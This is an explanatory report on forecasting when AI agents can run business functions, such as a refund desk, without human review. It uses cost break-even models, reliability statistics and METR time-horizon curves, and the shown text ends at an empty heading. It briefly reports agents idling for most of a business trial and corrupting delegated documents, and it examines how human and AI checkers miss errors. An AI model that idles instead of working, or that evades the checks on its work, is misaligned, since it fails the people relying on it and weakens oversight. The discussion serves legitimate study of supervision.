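# Forecasting when AI can run a business function with little supervision

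## What a capability threshold is and why it may come as a surprise

A capability threshold is the level of performance at which a particular use of a technology becomes workable. Below that level, the technology can improve for years without much changing what people do with it. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about AI, gives the example of digital cameras in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a 2024 essay on the blog One Useful Thing. Digital cameras were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid. Mollick says they then dominated the market within a couple of years.

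The sales dates mostly support this, though the change took somewhat longer than "a couple of years". According to Fstoppers' *12 Weeks of Christmas*, digital cameras first sold in significant numbers in 1999, outsold film cameras by 2003, and made up almost the whole market by 2005. The University of Tokyo's *From film to digital*, which uses industry shipment data, dates the changeover to around 2002, after 160 years of film.

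Someone who followed the resolution trend and knew that Polaroid quality was the level that mattered could probably have predicted the year of the change to within two or three years. The level was harder to identify than the trend, though it is much easier to identify now than it would have been in 1995. Later events in the same market show the risk of being too confident about it. Camera shipments peaked at more than 120 million a year and then collapsed between 2010 and 2023, a fall that PetaPixel's *The Rise and Crash of the Camera Industry in One Chart* (2024) attributes to the smartphone. Early smartphones took worse pictures than the compact cameras they replaced, but the pictures were good enough and people already had the phones in their pockets. A forecast based on image quality alone would have missed the collapse.

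AI models improve fairly steadily on many measures, but a business can stop checking an AI's work only once that work is good enough despite its errors. Until then, it has to pay for the checking. So even if the AI improves steadily, a firm might check its work for several years and then stop within a short period. The question is whether anyone can predict when that will happen for a given kind of work, and how much to trust such a prediction.

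### Tasks, functions and supervision

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result the tool returns, and chooses again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

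Supervision here means a human checking, correcting or approving an AI's work during the work or before it takes effect. A clerk who reads each refund before the money is sent is supervising, but a manager who looks at the refund total at the end of the quarter is not. The distinction can be unclear. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI output from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that it was usable without edits. Output with that rating is close to unsupervised work, but a person still had to read it to find out that it needed no edits, and this reading is a large part of the work of supervision.

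A business function is a continuing area of work in a firm, such as customer support or bookkeeping. It differs from a task mainly in that it doesn't end. A task usually comes with a description, and somebody can check the result when it is over. In a function, the agent has to notice what needs doing, remember what it promised a customer three weeks ago, and deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes. For example, an invoice that it misfiles in March is still wrong when the accounts close in December. High volume also makes a low error rate matter. An agent that handles 99% of support requests correctly will probably get any single request right, but at 200 requests a day it gives about two wrong answers daily, or about sixty a month, and without a supervisor, customers are the first to find them.

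A small trial shows the gap between completing tasks and running a business. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the testers gave an agent a live iPhone app with 61 users, a computer, an email account and $350, and told it to grow the business. The agent made several legitimate changes to the app's code, then spent most of its 24 hours searching for a way to reach customers. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue. The agent could do the coding tasks, but nobody had written down what its task was for the rest of the day. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the same testers later gave seven models a computer each and 72 hours. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of that time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. An ordinary benchmark would never reveal that failure, because it always supplies the next question.

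Some benchmarks try to measure this. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, built one in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark tests whether a model can stay coherent over the very long periods that managing a business requires. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, ends the year with about $15,500 on average. The customers and suppliers are also simulated.

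### Three kinds of jump

When people say that AI has "jumped", they may mean that a model can do something new, that its score has risen sharply, or that people have suddenly begun to rely on it. Any of these can happen without the others, and much confusion about forecasts comes from predicting one and checking the prediction against another.

Early in 2024, Mollick asked GPT-4 to copy data from documents into charts, and the results were bad. A few months later, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this kind of job almost flawlessly. The two newer models scored about the same on many benchmarks, yet Mollick and many other users felt that Claude had crossed some threshold in understanding complex language. His essay offers weak evidence for this, a single question about a passage of *Hamlet* that only Claude got right. Still, a real difference in ability could fail to show up in benchmark scores.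 This is more likely when a benchmark is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a model for which one such benchmark gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for the length of task it could manage. A large jump in ability could fall within that range unnoticed.

A benchmark score can also jump when ability improves gradually. If a scoring rule gives no credit for nearly right answers, a model that improves steadily may show no progress for a long time and then a sudden rise. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes a more general point that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but perhaps not how much better, so a small increase in score may reflect a huge gain in capability or almost none. The post gives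 the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would transform the world and raising it further would be a bonus. Unsupervised bookkeeping is roughly the reverse, because an agent that gets 60% of entries right and one that gets 90% right are both useless without a checker, and all the value comes from the last few percentage points.

High scores don't guarantee usable work either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and in November 2026 it tested the two top-scoring models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

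People don't always start relying on AI for a task when it first becomes able to do it. In 2024 Claude gained "artifacts", small programs that the model writes and runs for the user. GPT-4 had offered a similar and fuller feature for more than a year, but artifacts were quicker and easier to use. Mollick judged that this was enough to cross a threshold of use, with no new ability involved. Abilities can also exist for some time before anyone uses them. Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area and no ideas, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review in months. Some of the results came from a model that had been publicly available for almost two months, and they write that "models could already do this work before we noticed."

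People also come to rely on a machine without deciding to. Mollick planned to keep checking the AI's charts, "at least until I let my guard down". A firm may stop supervising an agent because the person checking its work gets bored, and from outside this would look just like the agent crossing a capability threshold. Forecasters therefore need to predict separately when an agent will be capable enough to justify ending supervision and when firms will actually end it.

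### Three positions on whether thresholds give warning

Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens, of the research group MIT FutureTech, hold that AI progress is smooth enough for people to see changes coming. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a range of tasks to nearly always succeeding, with a "rising tide", in which success rates improve on short and long tasks together. Based on more than 60,000 ratings by workers, Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress looks more like a rising tide. As Mertens told MIT Sloan, "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step." On this view, bookkeepers would watch AI get better at bookkeeping for years before it could do the job alone. That seems right about the average. But even a smoothly rising average crosses the level a particular firm requires on a particular day, and a firm that tracks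 only whether it can stop checking the AI's work will see no change until that day.

Forecasters who work with task-length trends also put dates on thresholds. Most of their data comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent should succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a week or a month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the series. The usual objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones.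 Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that they overstate the length of task AI can handle there by a factor of more than thirty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody knows where the critical level is. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they grant that METR's curve looks fairly smooth, but use nuclear fission to show that a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. A chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away if each leads to slightly more than one. Adding uranium raises that number smoothly past one without changing anything about the neutrons. They see something similar in the step from chimpanzees to humans, since human brains are three or four times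 larger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise built much alike. They argue that because nobody understands which change mattered, nobody can look at a current model and tell how far it is from a comparable step.

The fission comparison also gives some support to forecasting, because physicists had a theory of neutron behavior that let them calculate where a reaction would run away. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no such theory exists for intelligence, and they have a point about intelligence in general. Their argument is weaker against a forecast about a specific function such as invoice processing, where the required level of capability depends a good deal on things a firm can look up, like the cost of a wrong payment and the wages of the person who checks. But benchmarks may still be a poor measure of the agent's capability. If the work depends on an ability they don't test, a forecaster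 can know the firm's costs exactly and still have no idea how close the agent is to the required level.

### The position in December 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the length of such tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The same models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Agents have also failed to make a profit in recent trials of running whole businesses. In the newest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started five businesses each, and all fifteen lost money.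 But the trial lasted only 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), and few human founders would be in profit by then either. Starting a company is also a different job from taking over an existing company's support desk.

### The order of work

To forecast when AI can run a particular business function with little supervision, a forecaster must first define the threshold precisely enough that a later observer could tell whether an agent had reached it. The next step is to estimate how steeply success rises as models improve, because that determines whether the change takes months or years. Past jumps help with this estimate, once the forecaster has checked whether they came from the models or from the scoring. Extending a benchmark trend to a date makes sense only after these steps, and that date needs correcting for the difference between benchmark tasks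 and real work. Trials of AI in business provide a check on the corrected date, and the record of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how wide the error bars should be. Going through this process also makes it easier to judge how far such thresholds can be foreseen at all.

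## Stating the threshold so that it can be tested

Two people could watch the same refund desk for a year and still disagree about whether "AI can run our refund desk" had come true. One counts the refunds that went through, and the other remembers the customer who got $4,000 by mistake. A forecaster has to settle such disputes before the agent starts work, and the simplest way is to write the claim out in full:

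> From January to March 2028, an agent handles all refund requests under $500 that reach this firm's support desk. It hands at most 5% of them to a person. Auditors later check a sample of the rest and find errors in fewer than 1%. No single error costs the firm more than $5,000, and each case costs less than it would if staff reviewed the agent's work.

Whether an AI meets the threshold can depend on which cases it is tested on. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 simulated business workflows, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and used a program to check the company's records afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks but 8% of the auto insurance tasks, so a claim about "customer service" could be true or false depending on which tasks the judge had in mind. Even within one desk, a test set may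 contain far more hard cases than a normal week does. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to correct for this by sorting the cases into classes, estimating how often each class comes up in real use, and re-weighting the test results to match.

The 5% limit applies to the intervention rate, the share of cases in which a person has to step in. Without it, an agent could meet the error target by handing over everything difficult. The agent still has to pick the right cases to hand over, and agents are not very good at this. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 15 agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75.

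The forecaster should also set a separate threshold for each measure before seeing any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. If the measures were merged into one score, an agent that pays the wrong people could still pass by being fast and cheap. The 1% error limit should be based on the firm's costs.

### Break-even rates for one function

Suppose that a refund costs $8 to handle by hand and $0.50 with an agent, that a person can review the agent's work for $2, and that an error nobody catches costs $200. These prices are only an illustration. Suppose also that reviewers catch every error, that staff then redo the case by hand for the usual $8, and that staff never make mistakes themselves. If the agent gets a share *p* of cases right, the average cost per case in dollars is:

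- by hand: 8
- AI with review: 0.50 + 2 + 8(1 − *p*)
- AI without review: 0.50 + 200(1 − *p*)

Reviewed AI beats hand work when 2.50 + 8(1 − *p*) < 8, which means *p* > 2.50/8, or about 31%. Unreviewed AI beats hand work when 200(1 − *p*) < 7.50, which means *p* > 96.25%.

The threshold for running the desk unsupervised is higher than 96.25%, because a firm with an agent that good would otherwise use reviewed AI, which is cheaper than hand work once *p* passes 31%. The firm should stop reviewing only when 0.50 + 200(1 − *p*) < 2.50 + 8(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 192(1 − *p*) < 2, or *p* > 98.96%. It can therefore tolerate about one error in 96, whereas the comparison with hand work suggested one in 27.

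| Success rate | By hand | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8.00 | $8.50 | $150.50 |
| 60% | $8.00 | $5.70 | $80.50 |
| 90% | $8.00 | $3.30 | $20.50 |
| 97% | $8.00 | $2.74 | $6.50 |
| 99% | $8.00 | $2.58 | $2.50 |
| 99.5% | $8.00 | $2.54 | $1.50 |
| 99.9% | $8.00 | $2.51 | $0.70 |

"Useful" and "unsupervised" are therefore separate thresholds, and the cost of review sets the higher one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It says an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with no pattern to its failures, could be a good helper for a person but should not be left to work alone. In the table, that agent cuts the cost of a refund by more than half with review and more than doubles it without review.

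The table also suggests that firms will be slow to act. At 99% accuracy, dropping review saves eight cents a case, and few managers would take on a new kind of risk for that. The saving passes a dollar only at about 99.5%, and a firm that has to pay for the last gains in accuracy itself may never reach that level. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the cost of fine-tuning a model rises steeply at high accuracy, so it is often cheapest to automate part of the work and keep people for the rest.

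*GDPval* (2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, calculates the cost of reviewed AI with the same formula as the lower threshold. Its tasks cost $361 on average by hand and $86 to review, so the break-even success rate is about 24%. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to a human professional's 12.5% of the time, and using it made the tasks more expensive. o4-mini, at 29%, made them slightly cheaper, and GPT-5, at 39%, cut the cost by about 15%. So models passed the "useful" threshold on these tasks in 2025, if the reviewers caught every error. The formula has no term for errors that get past the reviewer, so it can't give the higher threshold.

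### What moves the thresholds

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people who checked an agent's steps overlooked small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

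Suppose reviewers at the refund desk catch 80% of errors. Each error by the agent then costs an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 200 = $46.40 under review, instead of $8. Reviewed AI beats hand work only if the agent gets more than 88% of cases right, up from 31%. The higher threshold falls only slightly, from 98.96% to 98.70%, because the review a firm gives up is worth a little less. Human mistakes affect it even less: if staff get 1% of cases wrong, it falls from 98.96% to 98.95%. Uncertainty about how careful the reviewers are therefore mainly affects the forecast of when AI becomes useful.

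Prices affect the higher threshold more. With perfect reviewers, it equals 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the difference between the cost of an error and the cost of doing the work by hand. If better software cuts the cost of a review from $2 to $0.50, the threshold rises to 99.74%, so the firm should let the agent work alone only if it makes at most a quarter of the errors the old threshold allowed. Good review tools therefore lead firms to use AI sooner but supervise it for longer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a pressure in the other direction, because checking needs experienced people, whose wages may rise faster than their efficiency. If a review came to cost $4, the threshold would fall to 97.92%.

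Cheaper errors also lower the threshold. If an uncaught error costs the firm $50 instead of $200, it can stop reviewing at 95.24%. The same is true if the error still does $200 of harm but customers bear $150 of it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a similar conflict inside a firm, where handing work to an AI can benefit the worker but hurt the employer, who has more at stake. A forecast therefore needs to specify whose costs it uses.

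A second model could review the work for a few cents, but then no person is supervising, so the two models together have to meet the higher threshold. If the agent gets 5% of cases wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, the pair gets 0.5% of cases wrong, which is good enough. The checker's miss rate has to be measured on the agent's actual errors, though, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the overlap grows with capability. If the checker shares the blind spots behind half of the agent's errors, the pair would get at least 2.5% of cases wrong.

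The formula so far treats a review as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets reviewers decide how long to look. The resulting formula is nearly the same, but uses the average time needed to find an error in place of the cost of a review. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, checking is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85%. Above that rate, a well-informed reviewer responds to a better agent by checking less, so the share of all cases that go out with an error stays at 0.85% and customers would notice no improvement. If this is right, progress would show up in the minutes staff spend checking each case, which should fall by a fixed amount each time the error rate drops tenfold. The fall may be less smooth, though. When Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, the reviewer switched between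 checking everything and checking almost nothing near the break-even point.

### What a rate per case leaves out

In the model, every error costs $200, but the cost of real errors varies widely. When experts looked again at the tasks where GPT-5 had lost to a human in *GDPval*, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker, and called about 3% of the failures catastrophic. Suppose one refund in 10,000 goes wrong in a way that costs $50,000. That adds $5 to the average cost of an unreviewed case, while dropping review never saves more than $2. If reviewers would catch such errors, the firm should keep review even if the agent gets everything else right. This is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as a separate limit. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets a pass rate such as 95% for ordinary rules in the agent's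 acceptance test, but requires the agent to pass every repeated trial of every test case on rules about safety and authority. That standard is sensible, though passing every trial in a small test is weak evidence about a one-in-10,000 event.

Errors can also accumulate. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models long series of edits to real documents from 52 fields. Each edit came with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again, so a perfect model would have returned the original. The best models of early 2026 had corrupted about a quarter of the content after 20 steps. Results from a short test would have been a poor guide to results from a long one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two steps, but after 20 steps GPT-5 preserved only 48% and Kimi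 64%. Newer models probably do better, and a bookkeeping program would prevent some of this damage. Still, a claim about a function should cover at least one full cycle of the work, such as a financial quarter, so that earlier mistakes have time to show up.

Legal responsibility stays with people and firms. The law firm Baker Botts explains that California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the AI law database AGORA's entry *California AB 316*, defendants can still dispute causation or point to other people's fault. The cost of an error should therefore include expected legal claims. Even with those included, the manager who answers for the agent may want a reviewer long after review costs more than the errors it prevents.

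A rate per case can also hide a part of the function that the agent can't do at all. ERP News reports that in one benchmark of accounting work, models got more than 90% of transaction classifications and journal entries right but did much worse at the month-end close. If a firm had 3,000 entries and one close a month, an agent that got every entry right but failed every close would have a success rate of 99.97%, and the firm would have no usable accounts. The claim should list components like the close and set a standard for each.

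### Reliability over repeated runs

Two refund agents might both be right 95% of the time. One always mishandles refunds in foreign currencies, which make up 5% of requests, so the firm can route those to a person and stop reviewing the rest. The other fails on 5% of requests with no pattern, so the firm has to keep reviewing every request. Researchers tell such agents apart by running each task several times and comparing the average success rate with pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* runs succeed.

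Li and colleagues ran each of their workflows 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and on 47.5% of the workflows it succeeded all 20 times. Kimi-K3 was only nine points behind on average, at 57.4%, but succeeded all 20 times on just 17.6% of the workflows. Opus 5 seems to do a large group of jobs dependably, since it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row if its failures had been spread evenly across the workflows. A firm could start with those jobs. None of the 14 off-the-shelf models came close to 98.96% overall, and the best result in any one kind of business was 82%, by Kimi-K3 in retail.

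Other benchmarks show both intermittent and repeated failures. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were one-third to one-half as high when all three runs had to pass as when one pass was enough. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs passed all five times. But *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found failures that recurred on every attempt. For one type of decision in its tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts.

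Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability more broadly by scoring 15 models on twelve measures, including consistency between runs, tolerance of reworded requests, and whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on a customer service benchmark and almost none on a benchmark of open-ended research tasks. A faulty formula in the first version of the study gave a consistency score of zero to any task where the runs disagreed even once. After correcting it and adding newer models, the researchers still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

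This lag is real, but it is weaker evidence about the higher threshold than it seems. The corrected consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker gets 17% of tasks right and still has a better consistency score than ten of the other fourteen. An agent that is right 99% of the time must score at least 0.96, so consistency will catch up if accuracy gets that far. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent will be better at flagging its likely mistakes or make rare, severe ones less often.

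### How many cases the claim needs

Suppose the refund agent has made no errors so far. How long must that go on before the firm can believe that its error rate is below break-even? If the true error rate is *f* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

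With *f* at 1.04%, the firm needs 287 error-free cases. For an error rate of one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000. The number needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests and concludes that ordinary benchmarks are large enough to rule out common failures but far too small to rule out rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial solution by using the worst results among about a thousand queries to predict the worst among 100,000.

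A desk that handles 200 requests a day gets through 287 cases in under two days and 3,000 in about two weeks. A firm that closes its books once a month would need 24 years to reach 287 closes. This kind of proof isn't available for functions made up of a few large jobs, so a forecaster should expect supervision of them to last longer, however capable the agent is.

The test is also hard to pass. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half of what the firm can tolerate, has only a 24% chance of getting through 287 cases without an error. One with an error rate of 0.1% has a 75% chance. Allowing one error improves these chances somewhat but raises the number of cases to 454. So an agent may cross the threshold long before anyone can show that it has. A claim should therefore allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes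 45 of 50 trials, which puts its true pass rate between 79% and 96%, so a test against a threshold of 85% is inconclusive.

All of these numbers are correct only if the cases are independent, and they rarely are. If the agent misreads one supplier's invoices, it will probably misread all of them, and testing 287 cases without that supplier won't reveal the problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that repeating the same tasks removes only the noise between runs and leaves the uncertainty about tasks the test didn't include. For example, Li and colleagues did 10,140 runs with Opus 5, but the margin of error they report is about what 600 independent cases would give. The firm's 287 cases should therefore be 287 different requests, drawn at random from real ones.

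The requests also change. A supplier may redesign its invoice or start sending a different type of file, and *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) found that a change of format alone can cause a model to make errors. Running the model three times and taking the majority answer does not correct an error that the format causes each time.

A new version of the model restarts the count, even if it is better in general. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 58% of the workflows, while the older GPT-5.4 completed 65%. On auto insurance the gap was 16 points. A firm that tested the old model and then upgraded would have been relying on evidence about a different agent. A firm can partly protect itself by delaying upgrades and auditing a random sample of finished cases every week. These audits don't count as supervision because they happen after the work has taken effect,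 so the claim can still come true while they continue.

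## Working out how steeply success will rise

The refund firm can start using a reviewed agent once the agent gets 31% of cases right, but has to keep reviewing its work until it gets 98.96% right. Going from the first rate to the second might take under three years if success rises steeply, or more than ten if it rises gently.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent must get every step right, and its chance of a mistake is the same at each step. Its chance of completing the task is then its success rate per step raised to the power of 50.

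| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

In tests of single steps, an agent's success rate would rise from 95% to 99%, which looks like modest progress, but in tests of whole tasks it would rise from 8% to 61%.

Success rises much more slowly over the last stretch. To get 98.96% of these tasks right, the agent can make only one mistake in about 4,800 steps. If it started at 98% per step and halved its errors every year, its success rate on whole tasks would start at 36% and rise each year to 61%, 78%, 88%, 94%, 97%, 98.4% and 99.2%. It would be worth using with review from the start, but the firm would still be reviewing its work more than six years later. So a long chain of steps can make an agent useful quite suddenly without making the need for supervision end suddenly.

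The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on the same multiplication in 1993. His O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, holds that a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task wastes the good work in all the others. An agent that handles nine stages of a job with 99% success and the tenth with 50% completes the whole job 46% of the time. Making the nine good stages perfect would raise that only to 50%, while bringing the weak stage up to 99% would raise it to 90%. A forecaster who tracks the average score across the ten stages could easily miss the second improvement, because the average would rise just five points, from 94% to 99%, while the output of finished jobs nearly doubled.

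Mertens and colleagues use a similar idea to model how AI automates work. In their model, an AI succeeds at a task only if it completes a chain of critical steps without a fatal mistake, but the chain doesn't have to grow in proportion to the time the task takes. For example, answering forty complaints takes a person forty times as long as answering one, but a mistake in one reply doesn't necessarily ruin the others. An AI that can do the short version of this kind of work can mostly do the long version too.

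Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If the agent with 98% success per step catches and fixes nine errors in ten, it completes the 50-step task 90% of the time instead of 36%. Raising its accuracy per step to 99% then adds only about five percentage points, compared with about 24 if it couldn't fix errors. Success therefore rises less steeply when agents can correct themselves, as long as the share of errors they catch stays the same. If that share improves too, an agent that makes half as many errors and misses half as large a share of them leaves only a quarter as many uncorrected.

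### The half-life model

The chain calculation requires a count of steps, which nobody has for most real tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) replaced steps with time and suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Success then falls with task length the way radioactive material decays, and the agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time).

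The other horizons follow directly. Let *T* be the 50% horizon. A task of length 2*T* is like two tasks of length *T* in a row, so the agent succeeds on it 25% of the time. In general, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to a required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *T* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

For *p* = 80%, the horizon is 0.322*T*, about a third of the 50% horizon. For *p* = 99%, it is 0.0145*T*, about one sixty-ninth. As a check, three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each have a 51% chance of all succeeding, and sixty-nine stretches at 99% each have a 50% chance.

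The model also gives the delay between agents completing tasks of a given length half the time and completing them almost every time. METR's time horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so he calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At the more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delays would be about six months and just under two years.

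### Checking the model against METR's figures

Ord's best evidence at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of one quarter, which is not far from a third. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly one fifth as long as 50% horizons across all the models tested. The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon works out at a little over one hour, or about one eleventh as long.

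Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the way METR fits its curve, rather than from newer models being very capable but erratic. METR assumes that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Such a curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. Real agents occasionally fail those, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

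METR tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about one eleventh to somewhat less than a quarter, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

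Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR found that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that researchers' estimates are a little less accurate. Correcting for these errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR is very unsure of both numbers. METR also found that its curves predicted results on new tasks best when every model had the same slope, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise. I would not forecast from this evidence that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is widening.

 

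### Curves in which the failure rate falls

The half-life model has a bigger problem than its 80% ratio. Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models failed at a lower rate throughout the task, but *k* showed no clear trend. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

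The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% success but a large one near 99%. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR's curve has a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, the average that *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports for METR's original tasks.

| Required success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
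|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 25 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 57 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 3.6 min | 37 seconds |

Suppose a refund takes a person ten minutes and refunds behave like METR's software tasks, which is a generous assumption. To get 98.96% of refunds right, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 11 hours under the half-life model, 32 hours on METR's curve, or 180 hours on the Weibull curve. Going from 11 hours to 180 takes four doublings, so the choice of curve alone moves the date by more than a year at the recent pace and by more than two years at the older one.

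Existing data can't settle which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's type of curve for seven others. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he notes that it gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR has about 230. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it, but it expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar pace to horizons at other success rates.

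The refund desk handles 10,000 cases in fifty days. Once the firm is using an agent with review, it can measure the agent's failure rate directly and doesn't need to convert a 50% horizon into a 99% one.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

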